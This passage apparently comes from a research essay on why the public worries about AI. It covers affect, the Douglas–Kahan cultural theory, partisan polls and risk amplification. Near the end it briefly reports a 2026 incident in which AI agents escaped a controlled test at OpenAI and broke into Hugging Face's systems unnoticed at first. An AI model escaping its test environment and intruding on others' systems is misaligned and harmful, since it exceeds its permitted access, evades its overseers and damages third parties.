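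Two of the three low-benefit texts had also failed in the original experiment. Efendić and colleagues suggest that a list of weak benefits may produce little feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom dangerous. If the same is true of AI, calling chatbots overhyped will not make them seem more dangerous, but good news about AI will make it seem somewhat safer.

Neither team measured how people felt about the three technologies. The experiments show that information about risk changes perceived benefit and that good news about benefits lowers perceived risk, but not whether feelings cause these changes. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. They found that the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit was slightly stronger among Americans who were in a pleasant mood. But being in a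 good mood is different from feeling good about natural gas, and few participants were in a bad mood.

### How Germans and AI experts rated 71 scenarios

The best evidence on AI comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population each rated a random 15 of 71 one-line scenarios about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI creates many jobs". They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and its "value", meaning whether they would consider it positive or negative. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) then compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI researchers, 77 of them in Germany, recruited through professional contacts and emails.

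| Scales run from −100 to +100 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Average risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Average benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Average value | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Risk–benefit correlation across people | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Risk–benefit correlation across scenarios | −0.52 | −0.53 |

The public gave a positive value to only 16 of the 71 scenarios. They rated AI that "improves our health" highest (23.8) and misuse by criminals lowest (−66.1). The researchers chose the scenarios and included many unpleasant ones, so the averages are less informative about attitudes to AI in general than the differences between groups and the correlations are.

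Members of the public who saw more risk in AI saw much less benefit in it. This link was about half as strong among experts, as expected if knowledge helps people judge risk and benefit separately. Across scenarios rather than people, though, the link was equally strong in both groups. Some of that link comes from the scenarios themselves, since nearly anyone would rate "AI is misused by criminals" as risky and useless without relying on a general feeling about AI.

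Feelings about AI also did not affect every judgement. The public's estimates of how likely a scenario was had almost no correlation with the value they gave it (0.05 across scenarios).

Brauner and colleagues used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from others, to see how risk and benefit combine. Across the 71 scenarios, the two equations are:

- Public: value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit
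- Experts: value = −7.0 − 0.483 × risk + 0.795 × benefit

In the scenario where AI decides on medical treatments, the public rated the risk at 45.9 and the benefit at 5.8, so their equation gives a value of 1.4 − 23.1 + 4.1 = −17.6. Their actual value rating was −15.1. Experts rated the risk at 12.8 and the benefit at 55.1, so their equation gives −7.0 − 6.2 + 43.8 = 30.6. Their actual rating was 38.5.

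Almost the whole gap in predicted value exists because the public and experts see different amounts of risk and benefit in medical AI, rather than because they weigh the two differently. If the public kept their own ratings but used the experts' weights, the predicted value would be −24.6, lower than with their own weights. If experts used the public's weights, it would be about 34. Different weights may matter more when people are compared instead of scenarios. In that comparison, risk counted about half as much for experts (a weight of −0.195) as for the public (−0.361), while benefit counted nearly as much for experts (0.623) as for the public (0.703).

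The same personal traits were also correlated with both ratings, in opposite directions. Older Germans saw more risk in AI (a correlation of 0.20) and less benefit (−0.18). Those who felt more able to understand and use AI saw less risk (−0.18) and more benefit (0.27). This pattern would appear if such traits affected a general feeling about AI. But age, gender and the two measures of readiness for technology and AI together explained only 6% of the variation in perceived risk and 10% in perceived benefit, so most of the differences in how people feel about AI must have other causes.

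### How Americans feel about AI

Most Americans have several feelings about AI at once, and wariness is more common than fear. In early April, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 US adult citizens a list of ten words and asked which described how they felt about advances in AI. They chose nearly three each on average. "Cautious" came first with 54%, followed by "concerned" (47%), "skeptical" (38%) and "curious" (31%). "Hopeful" and "scared" tied at 23%, followed by "excited" (16%) and "overwhelmed" (14%).

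NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March to rate their feelings towards 14 subjects, including people, groups and places. For AI, 26% were positive, 46% negative and 27% neutral. AI's net rating of −20 was lower than those of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), at −18, and every other subject except the Democratic Party (−22) and Iran (−53). But most voters' feelings about AI were mild, with only 27% choosing "very positive" or "very negative", compared with 76% for Donald Trump and 73% for ICE.

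The same poll suggests that negative feelings about AI don't fully explain judgements of its risk. 57% of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and 34% said the opposite. Only 46% felt negative about AI, so at least 11% of voters thought the risks were greater without feeling negative about it.

Other polls mostly agree on the direction of feeling but not on its strength. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, by Pew, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and just 9% more excited than concerned. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) is an exception, with 46% of Americans favorable to AI and 45% unfavorable in October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The lack of a large neutral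 group does not explain the contrast with NBC, because only 36% of NBC's non-neutral voters were positive. The wording, the pollster's sample and seven months of news could all have contributed. Feelings that vary this much between polls cannot easily explain concern unless concern varies with them.

A single good or bad feeling about AI also can't easily explain why some people expect both great good and great harm from it. Polls in September 2026 found many such people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) has its main finding in its title. Eom and colleagues found that a majority of Americans expected harmful outcomes from AI in science and technology and a majority expected valuable ones, so at least 21% of respondents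 must have expected both. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, an article on trust in AI in China, cites a growing number of studies in which people rate AI high on both risk and benefit.

These findings are consistent with the German correlations. A correlation of −0.64 still allows for many people who see both large risks and large benefits, and a population can expect large benefits overall even though its more worried members expect smaller ones. But the findings mean that the affect heuristic describes a tendency with many exceptions.

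### Whether the feeling comes first

Brauner and colleagues treat value as the result of perceived risk and benefit. The affect heuristic reverses this order, with an overall feeling producing both the risk and benefit ratings. Their regression explains 96% of the differences in value between scenarios for the public, but it cannot show whether the feeling or the ratings came first.

The published correlations can also be used to check whether a single feeling produced both the risk and benefit ratings. If it did, and the value question measured that feeling, risk and benefit ratings should be uncorrelated among people who gave AI the same value. The overall risk–benefit correlation should then equal the product of the risk–value and benefit–value correlations. Among the German public, those are −0.75 and 0.87, which gives a product of −0.65, and the actual risk–benefit correlation is −0.64.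 For experts, the product and the actual correlation are both −0.30.

This close match is good evidence for a general feeling, but it could have two other causes. Participants rated different sets of 15 scenarios, and someone who happened to get grim ones would report more risk and less benefit without having any general feeling about AI. The value question also calls for a judgment, which people may reach by thinking. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that fast ratings of one-line scenarios capture gut reactions better than considered views, so their method may make feelings look more important than they are when people have time to think.

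Across scenarios the check fails. The product is −0.72, but the actual correlation between risk and benefit is −0.52. Among scenarios the public valued equally, the riskier ones therefore also tended to seem more beneficial. For example, self-driving cars and a higher standard of living thanks to AI received almost the same value (3.6 and 3.4), but people saw twice as much risk in the cars (36.1 compared with 18.1) and also more benefit (22.3 compared with 16.7). This pattern is what we would expect if people weighed risks against benefits.

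A general feeling may therefore better explain why one nurse worries about AI and her colleague does not than why people fear some uses of AI more than others. Dread explains the difference between the nurses poorly. But a general feeling also gives people no reason to prefer one remedy to another. When Brauner and colleagues asked what AI governance should mainly focus on, 45% of the German public chose human control and supervision, compared with 13% for transparency and 12% for data protection. The dread account fits that answer better, since lack of control is one of the qualities that make a hazard frightening.

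People can also have good reasons for linking risk and benefit. An AI system that often gets drug doses wrong is both less useful and more dangerous than an accurate one, so a patient who hears that a system has become more useful can sensibly conclude that it is also safer. This reasoning fails when greater ability increases both risk and benefit. A system that is better at designing medicines may also be better at designing poisons, so someone who hears about the medicines and concludes that the system is safer may be wrong.

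To test whether people reason about AI's risks or follow a feeling, researchers could randomly assign them to three groups. The first would read about a benefit, such as AI finding a new antibiotic. The second would see AI paired with pleasant images that contain no information about it, and the third would see neither. All three groups would then say how they feel about AI and rate several of its risks, including some unrelated to antibiotics, such as fraud.

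| What produces perceived risk | After news of the antibiotic | After pleasant images |
|---|---|---|
| A general feeling | All AI risks seem smaller, including fraud | All AI risks seem smaller |
| Reasoning from benefit to risk | Only medical risks seem smaller | No change |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | No change | No change |

No experiment of this kind on AI seems to have been published. The framing experiment by Brodeur and colleagues does not isolate the effect of feelings, because a favorable account of AI's environmental effects may directly lower people's estimates of environmental harm. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) comes closer by setting out a test of whether emotional trust in a humanlike chatbot changes how risky people think it would be to follow its investment advice. That test would show whether feelings affect the perceived risk of one recommendation, but it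 would not measure concern about AI as a whole.

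## The view that group values and party produce concern

One possible source of people's general feeling about AI is the groups they belong to. Two people can read the same news and react differently because AI means different things to those around them. A libertarian shop owner may hear a warning about AI as an excuse for more regulation, while a union organizer may hear it as further proof that big companies put profit first. The older version of this explanation attributes such reactions to deep values. A newer version attributes them to party loyalty, and it predicts that concern about AI in the United States will divide Democrats from Republicans.

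### From Douglas and Wildavsky to Kahan

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the original theory in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people notice dangers when doing so supports their way of life and overlook dangers when noticing them would threaten it. A community that can blame a danger on people who break its rules has a reason to restrict those people.

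Douglas and Wildavsky sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do. Their main example was environmental risk, which they expected individualists to dismiss because accepting it would lead to restrictions on commerce. They expected people who value hierarchy to dismiss it too, because it implies that those in charge are incompetent. They expected egalitarians, who see industry as a source of unfair inequality, to readily believe that industry does harm.

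Testing this theory requires measuring people's values. Wildavsky's student Karl Dake built the first scales, one for each worldview, from surveys in San Francisco and Oakland in the early 1990s. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan objects that a person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, leaving the theory with no prediction for that person. He and his colleagues instead use two scales, each running between opposites.

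The first scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Its items include claims that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights and that society would be better off if wealth were more equal. The second runs from individualism to communitarianism, the belief that society should look after its members. Its items include claims that government interferes too much in everyday life and that society should make sure everyone's basic needs are met.

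In the short version, each scale has six items, three for each end. Suppose Dana, the invented nurse, answers from 1 to 6, with 6 meaning strong agreement, and gives 2 to each individualist item and 5 to each communitarian one. The researcher subtracts each communitarian answer from 7, which turns the 5s into 2s, and averages all six. Dana's score of 2 puts her towards the communitarian end. Her scores on the two scales together give her position on a map of values.

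Researchers check such scales with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well a scale's items agree with one another. For k items with an average correlation of r, and with every item counted equally,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kahan reports an alpha of 0.76 for the short individualism scale and 0.84 for the short hierarchy scale. Each scale has six items, so these alphas correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.35 and 0.47. The items are related, but each person's score is only approximate.

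Many of the items are also political opinions. One in the longer version states that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money. People who agree with it will probably oppose AI regulation too, but their agreement does little to explain why. The scales are more informative when researchers use them to predict beliefs about facts, such as how likely an AI accident is, because none of the items mention AI.

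### Why people might gain from sharing their group's view

Cultural cognition is Kahan's term for the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. He has argued that this can be rational for the individual. Suppose a programmer whose friends and colleagues are all enthusiastic about AI starts to think it may end humanity. One person's opinion has almost no effect on how companies develop AI, but by expressing it the programmer could lose friends and perhaps a promotion. Agreeing with the group is therefore safer for the programmer, even if the group is wrong and everyone would be better off if more people spoke up.

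People also have an innocent reason to follow those around them. Kahan, in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, points out that nobody can check most of the science they rely on. People manage by noticing whom others trust, and this usually works.

The first argument applies best to dangers that face society as a whole. People who misjudge whether AI will take their own job may themselves be harmed by the mistake, for example if they fail to retrain. If Kahan is right, group loyalty should affect fears for humanity more than fears for one's own job.

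### Nanotechnology and the risks that never divide people

In an experiment published in 2009, Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues tested cultural cognition on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. Most Americans knew little about it. Participants who gave their opinions without reading about it had similar views regardless of their worldviews. Among those who first read a balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, people with hierarchical and individualist values were more favorable, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values were more worried.

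Everyone in the second group had read the same text, so the division must have come from how they interpreted it. If people respond to information about AI the same way, a campaign to give the public balanced information could divide people who had agreed.

But nanotechnology itself never became divisive. Kahan notes that activists tried for more than a decade to raise fears about it without success, while some 2,000 consumer products came to use it. In a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans, he compared people's ratings of various risks with their position on a scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. The correlations were −0.65 for global warming, −0.55 for private gun ownership and −0.50 for fracking, meaning that conservatives saw less risk. For six other hazards, including nanotechnology, genetically modified food and artificial sweeteners, the correlations were between −0.11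 and 0.04. Politics therefore accounted for 42% of the variation in perceived risk for global warming, but about 1% or less for each of the six.

Kahan accuses researchers of "ignoring the denominator", by which he means studying the few risks that divide the public and overlooking the far larger number that could have divided it but did not. The nanotechnology experiment shows how people may respond when given an account to read. Outside a laboratory, most people never read one, and an issue may never become associated with either side.

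### Which values predict attitudes to AI

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct test on AI. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers completing a graduate course in AI. They asked whether AI would benefit respondents and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". They then asked the same questions about six uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and autonomous weapons.

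The study measured four values with four items each. Individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's work. The other two were general risk aversion and techno-skepticism, a distrust of new technology and of the people who develop it.

To analyze the public's answers, they used a structural equation model, which is a set of equations that researchers estimate together. In simplified form, it is

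benefit = a × values + b × background + e₁

support = c × values + d × background + f × benefit + e₂

Background includes age, income and politics, and e₁ and e₂ are the variation the model doesn't explain. Values can affect support directly (c) or by changing how much benefit people expect (a × f). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also tested a version with a and c set to zero, so that values had no effect. That version fit the survey data less well, and in the full model all four values strongly predicted attitudes to AI.

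Perceived benefit predicted whether people wanted AI used, but not whether they wanted it governed, probably because people can expect AI to be beneficial and still think it needs rules. Someone who expects AI to detect cancer early will want hospitals to use it, but may also want them to test it first, and so may someone who expects harm from it.

The technology workers' answers fit this explanation. On five-point scales, they expected more benefit from AI than the public did, by 1.04 points for themselves and 0.82 for society, and they supported using it more strongly, by 1.17 points. They supported careful management only 0.28 points more than the public did, and supported government regulation almost equally (a difference of 0.02).

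The study is weaker evidence for cultural cognition than it seems. Two of the techno-skepticism items state that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and that the respondent worries about where technology is leading. People who agree with these statements have almost given their opinion of AI already, so the scale unsurprisingly predicts that opinion.

The technology workers also don't fit the pattern that Douglas and Wildavsky described for industrial risks. They were less individualistic than the public (by 0.53 on a standardized scale) and more egalitarian (by 0.26), which should have made them warier of a technology that large companies develop. Their training, careers or reasons for choosing the field may have outweighed these values. They were also less skeptical of technology and less averse to risk.

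The model assumes that values shape opinions of AI and not the reverse. That was reasonable in 2021, when AI was a minor public issue, but a model that reversed some of these effects might fit the data equally well. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the same values matter now that most people have an opinion of chatbots.

### Whether concern about AI splits by party

For several years Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did, although the theory seems to predict the reverse, because American egalitarians and communitarians tend to be Democrats. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Tech Brew (2025) puts the Republican lead on this question at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that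 the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

A stable national trend can hide a large political shift. The national figure barely moved during those last two years because the parties' changes nearly canceled out. It went from 52% to 50%, and was back at 52% in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

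Other repeated questions also show Democrats becoming more negative relative to Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a shift in confidence in the government to regulate AI and in companies to develop it responsibly. In an annual Harris poll on the reputations of well-known companies, reported by Axios, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

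| Negative answer | Earlier gap | Later gap | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | Republicans +13 (2023) | Democrats +1 (2025) | 14 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | Conservatives +3 (2023) | Liberals +17 (2026) | 20 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew) | Republicans +16 (2024) | Democrats +13 (2026) | 29 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew) | Republicans +1 (2024) | Democrats +12 (2026) | 13 |
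| Lower opinion of OpenAI (Axios Harris) | Democrats +1 (2024) | Democrats +12 (2026) | 11 |

The widest recent partisan gap in perceived risk, 24 points, comes from a September 2026 YouGov poll, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Pew had found a 1-point gap fifteen months earlier, but it asked a different question, so the two polls don't show how much the gap changed. If the two parties are equally large, the YouGov figures imply a correlation of about 0.24 between party and calling the risks very serious. That is well above Kahan's figures for nanotechnology and sweeteners, but well below his figure for global warming. The comparison is rough, because dividing people into two parties and two answers lowers the correlation.

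Workers' fears about their own jobs divide less by party. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses a large Gallup panel of American workers. Through 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By the first quarter of 2026, the two groups were 4.2 points apart.

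Partisan gaps are wider on questions that call for a less specific forecast. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Party may influence how people feel about their prospects more than it influences their predictions. That would fit Kahan's argument, because people have good reason to be accurate about their own jobs, but the three polls differ in too many ways to be sure.

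*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, July 2026) reports on a study of 6,056 Americans and Canadians by Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two colleagues. The study sorted people by what they believed AI would do to prices, wages and jobs. Many expected it to harm consumers and replace workers, and these people were more likely to support policies that delay job losses than policies that help workers adapt. The beliefs already divided voters along party lines.

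The survey dates back to November 2023, according to an account by one of the researchers on Caltech's website. Joe Biden was president then, and Republicans were the more concerned party in Pew's surveys. The study is good evidence that people's economic beliefs about AI had political associations early on, but it cannot show that the division has grown since, or that the parties divide the same way on every question.

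### Why the parties moved

Deep values seldom change much in two or three years, so they are unlikely to have caused the recent shift. People's associations with AI may have changed instead. Someone who once associated it with liberal technology companies may now associate it with billionaires close to President Trump. But the theory can explain greater concern among Republicans in 2023 and among Democrats in 2026 equally well, so it did not predict either.

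There are three more specific explanations. The first is elite cues, the signals from party leaders that shape their supporters' views. In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders traces the elite-driven account of how issues become partisan to Edward Carmines and James Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989). The second is that Democrats and Republicans differ in jobs and education, so AI affects them differently. The third is that people distrust whatever happens under a president they dislike.

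Partisan cues can't easily explain why Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that AI policy had no established partisan cues between 2019 and 2022, and that politicians of both parties supported early state laws. Age doesn't fully explain the gap either. In Pew's 2021 survey, concern ranged from 31% among adults under 30 to 43% among those 65 and over. Even if every Democrat had been under 30 and every Republican 65 or over, age would have produced a gap of only 12 points.

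Cues from political leaders became stronger after Trump returned to office and embraced AI, which Axios suggests may have reassured some Republicans. But these cues came mostly from one side. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier still complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that few leaders were taking a strong stand. Conservatives' concern about extinction hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while liberals' concern rose by 19 points. This trend could mean that Trump's enthusiasm held conservative concern steady when it would otherwise have risen, or that it alarmed liberals without affecting conservatives.

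Differences in jobs and education explain the partisan gap in AI use better than the gap in fears about AI. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, but Bloom and Makridis found that this gap was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for education. The recent gap in job fears was the only difference they could not explain in this way. Brookings, which mapped workers' exposure to AI by county, cites their work when cautioning that the politics of AI partly reflect where people work and what skills they have.

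Education is also too weak to explain the gap in YouGov's poll. In Bloom and Makridis's data, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree. If education were the only cause of a party gap, then

party gap = (0.57 − 0.30) × education gap

where the education gap is the difference between graduates and everyone else. A party gap of 24 points would require an education gap of 89 points, with nearly all graduates calling the risks very serious and hardly anyone else doing so. Occupation could account for some of the rest, but it would need an implausibly large effect.

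Dislike of the party in power is the explanation that best fits the figures on confidence in government. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Democrats had evidently not lost faith in regulation itself, since 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively in March 2025, while only 36% trusted their own country to do so.

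Dislike of the president works less well as an explanation for concern about AI's dangers. In 2023, under a Democratic president, conservatives were only 3 points more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity. Under Trump, liberals were 17 points more concerned than conservatives. If dislike of the president were the only cause, the two gaps should have been closer in size.

In Britain, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views saw AI's benefits more favorably across a range of uses, even though the center-left Labour Party had taken office a year before the report appeared. This is another reason for doubt, because values seem to matter there regardless of who governs, but voters had had little time to react to the new government.

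Company reputations may help separate the effects of jobs and politics. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products that threaten similar jobs, so if jobs were the main cause, the party gap should be about the same for both. In 2026 the gap was 12 points for OpenAI and 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. This comparison favors a political explanation, but with only two companies, other differences between them could be responsible. It also does not show whether people were following their leaders or reacting against the president.

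An experiment could test for elite cues by describing the same AI safety bill to randomly assigned groups and changing only who endorses it. If cues matter, Trump's endorsement should raise support among Republicans compared with a version that names nobody. Political events may also help separate the explanations. If Trump turned against AI while in office, the elite-cue explanation predicts that Republican concern would rise. If a Democrat became president and no leader changed position on AI, the explanation based on dislike of the party in power predicts that Democratic concern would fall and Republican concern would rise. Researchers would need to follow the same people throughout, because a party's level of concern may also change when worried voters switch parties.

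### Smaller gaps on some questions about regulation

Even when the parties differ widely on how serious AI's risks are, they sometimes differ less on what to do about them. In an AI Policy Institute poll described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. A 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found no party divide on whether the government should strictly regulate AI, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Overall, 58% agreed that it should.

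Annenberg found a much wider gap in early 2026 when it asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. It also asked whether Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Review advanced models before release (AI Policy Institute) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
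| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Harris would have done better than Trump (Annenberg) | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The party gap on regulation therefore seems to depend on how much a question leads people to judge the president. A question about reviewing models only describes a measure. Answering "too little" means criticizing a government that Trump leads, and the question about Harris almost asks people how they would vote. Even so, AI regulation had the smallest party gap of the eight policy areas in which Annenberg compared Harris with Trump. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

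Over half of Republicans said the government had done too little, although only 29% called the risks very serious in the later YouGov poll. People can want precautions without feeling alarmed, and the 29% excludes anyone who thinks the risks are fairly serious.

Agreement on regulation may weaken as proposals become more specific. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators and studied laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that early AI bills often passed with bipartisan support because their backers kept them away from issues that already divided the parties. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organized and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

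## The view that events and news coverage produce concern

Concern about AI sometimes rises faster than values or party loyalties usually change. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Between those surveys, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, and hundreds of AI researchers signed public warnings about the technology. The fourth explanation holds that events and news coverage cause shifts like this one. If so, concern should rise soon after alarming news. This prediction could be tested after AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into a real company's computers in the summer of 2026.

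### How a small accident becomes a large concern

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why accidents that experts consider minor sometimes cause huge public reactions. They compared society to a stereo receiver, which strengthens some signals and weakens others, and confusingly called both effects "amplification".

The process starts with an event, which can be an accident, a discovery or a report. The main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which released radiation that was unlikely to kill anyone.

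People then learn about the event from the news and from conversations with friends and co-workers. Four features of that information can raise concern. Repeated stories draw attention to a risk even when the coverage is balanced. People who see experts argue may conclude that nobody understands the hazard. Dramatic details are easy to remember, such as the report that a hydrogen bubble inside the Three Mile Island reactor could explode within two days. Symbols can also remind people of other dangers, as mushroom clouds do for nuclear energy.

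People then work out what the news means, usually with others. Kasperson and colleagues use the term "amplification stations" for the scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and ordinary people who receive a message, interpret it and pass it on. These people rely on mental shortcuts and their values, compare their views with those of their friends, and consider whether the event is a sign that worse ones are more likely (its signal value). A technology or place can also acquire a stigma, which leads people to avoid it.

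Finally, these reactions have effects of their own. Three Mile Island devastated the company that owned the plant, then led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering. Public alarm can also make a technology physically more dangerous. After the accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although those are by far the riskiest stages of running one.

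The effects can also reach competitors. When Switzerland ordered the burning of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French cheesemakers were at first delighted, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

Society can also play down a risk. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. Experts considered these risks serious, but the public showed relatively little interest in them.

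The theory is hard to prove wrong because it can explain both a rise in concern after an accident, as society amplifying the risk, and the lack of one, as society playing it down. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict how the public reacts. Researchers can test it only if they decide beforehand which features of an event should raise concern.

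### How repetition can stand in for evidence

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how concern can grow without new evidence. They called the process an availability cascade, after people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Each time someone repeats a claim, examples become easier to recall, so the claim seems more plausible and more people repeat it.

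Two pressures keep the cascade going. People who know little about a subject reasonably treat other people's beliefs as evidence, even though those people may only be repeating what they heard. People with doubts keep quiet because disagreeing could make them look ignorant or callous. Activists and others with something to gain may start a cascade on purpose. One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State next to a buried chemical dump. They argued that public alarm there went well beyond the evidence of harm.

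In a simple model, whether a group voices its concern about AI can depend on one person. Suppose the ten nurses on Dana's ward all find AI somewhat worrying, but most will say so only after enough others have. The first nurse will speak before anyone else has, the second needs one other person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first nurse speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have called AI dangerous. If the second nurse were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, nobody would follow the first. A visitor would then hear one nurse call AI dangerous instead of ten, though only one nurse's caution had changed.

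The same pressures could hide concern, for example in a company where everyone seems enthusiastic about AI. Pollsters could test for pressure to conform by asking the same question in an anonymous online form and through a live interviewer. If people exaggerate their concern to avoid disapproval, they should report more of it to the interviewer.

### Expert warnings came before accidents

For years, experts did more than accidents to make people aware of AI's gravest dangers. On Twitter between 2007 and 2018, discussion of AI's risks was mostly about threats to human existence. This theme became popular after the last quarter of 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Statements by prominent experts like Hawking, rather than any disaster, spread it. Twitter users are not typical of the public, though, and people may share a warning because it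 amuses them, so the posts are better evidence of what people noticed than of how worried they were.

Reminding people of expert warnings doesn't necessarily change their answers. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about pausing AI development, in a question that mentioned fears of profound risks, and then asked whether they were concerned about AI ending the human race. A second poll without the first question got almost identical results, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The comparison is imperfect because YouGov also made other changes, and the effects could have canceled out.

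The Pew series gives mixed support to the view that events produce concern. The 14-point jump in 2023 fits this view, but it could reflect the warnings, people's own experience of chatbots, or both. Since then the share has changed little, despite three more years of news about AI.

### What Americans heard in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither company knew at first. By August the independent evaluator METR had published an investigation. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a researcher left the AI company Anthropic in September over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%.

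The warnings reached a large audience. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. That figure does not measure awareness of the break-in.

These events should have raised concern if Kasperson and colleagues were right. Their 1988 paper listed kinds of news with high signal value and the message people might take from each. Three of these kinds of news have close counterparts in 2026.

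| News in the 1988 list | Message people may take from it | Counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous site | The managers are not in control | AI agents escape from a test |
| Officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are concealing the risks | A researcher leaves Anthropic |
| Chemicals are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged | A scientist at an AI company gives a chance above 10% of an existential catastrophe |

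Other features of the break-in could have kept people calm. Hackers often break into companies, so some readers may have seen it as a familiar kind of crime, even though the culprit was unusual. The break-in also had no obvious effect on most people's lives.

### Opinion before and after the break-in

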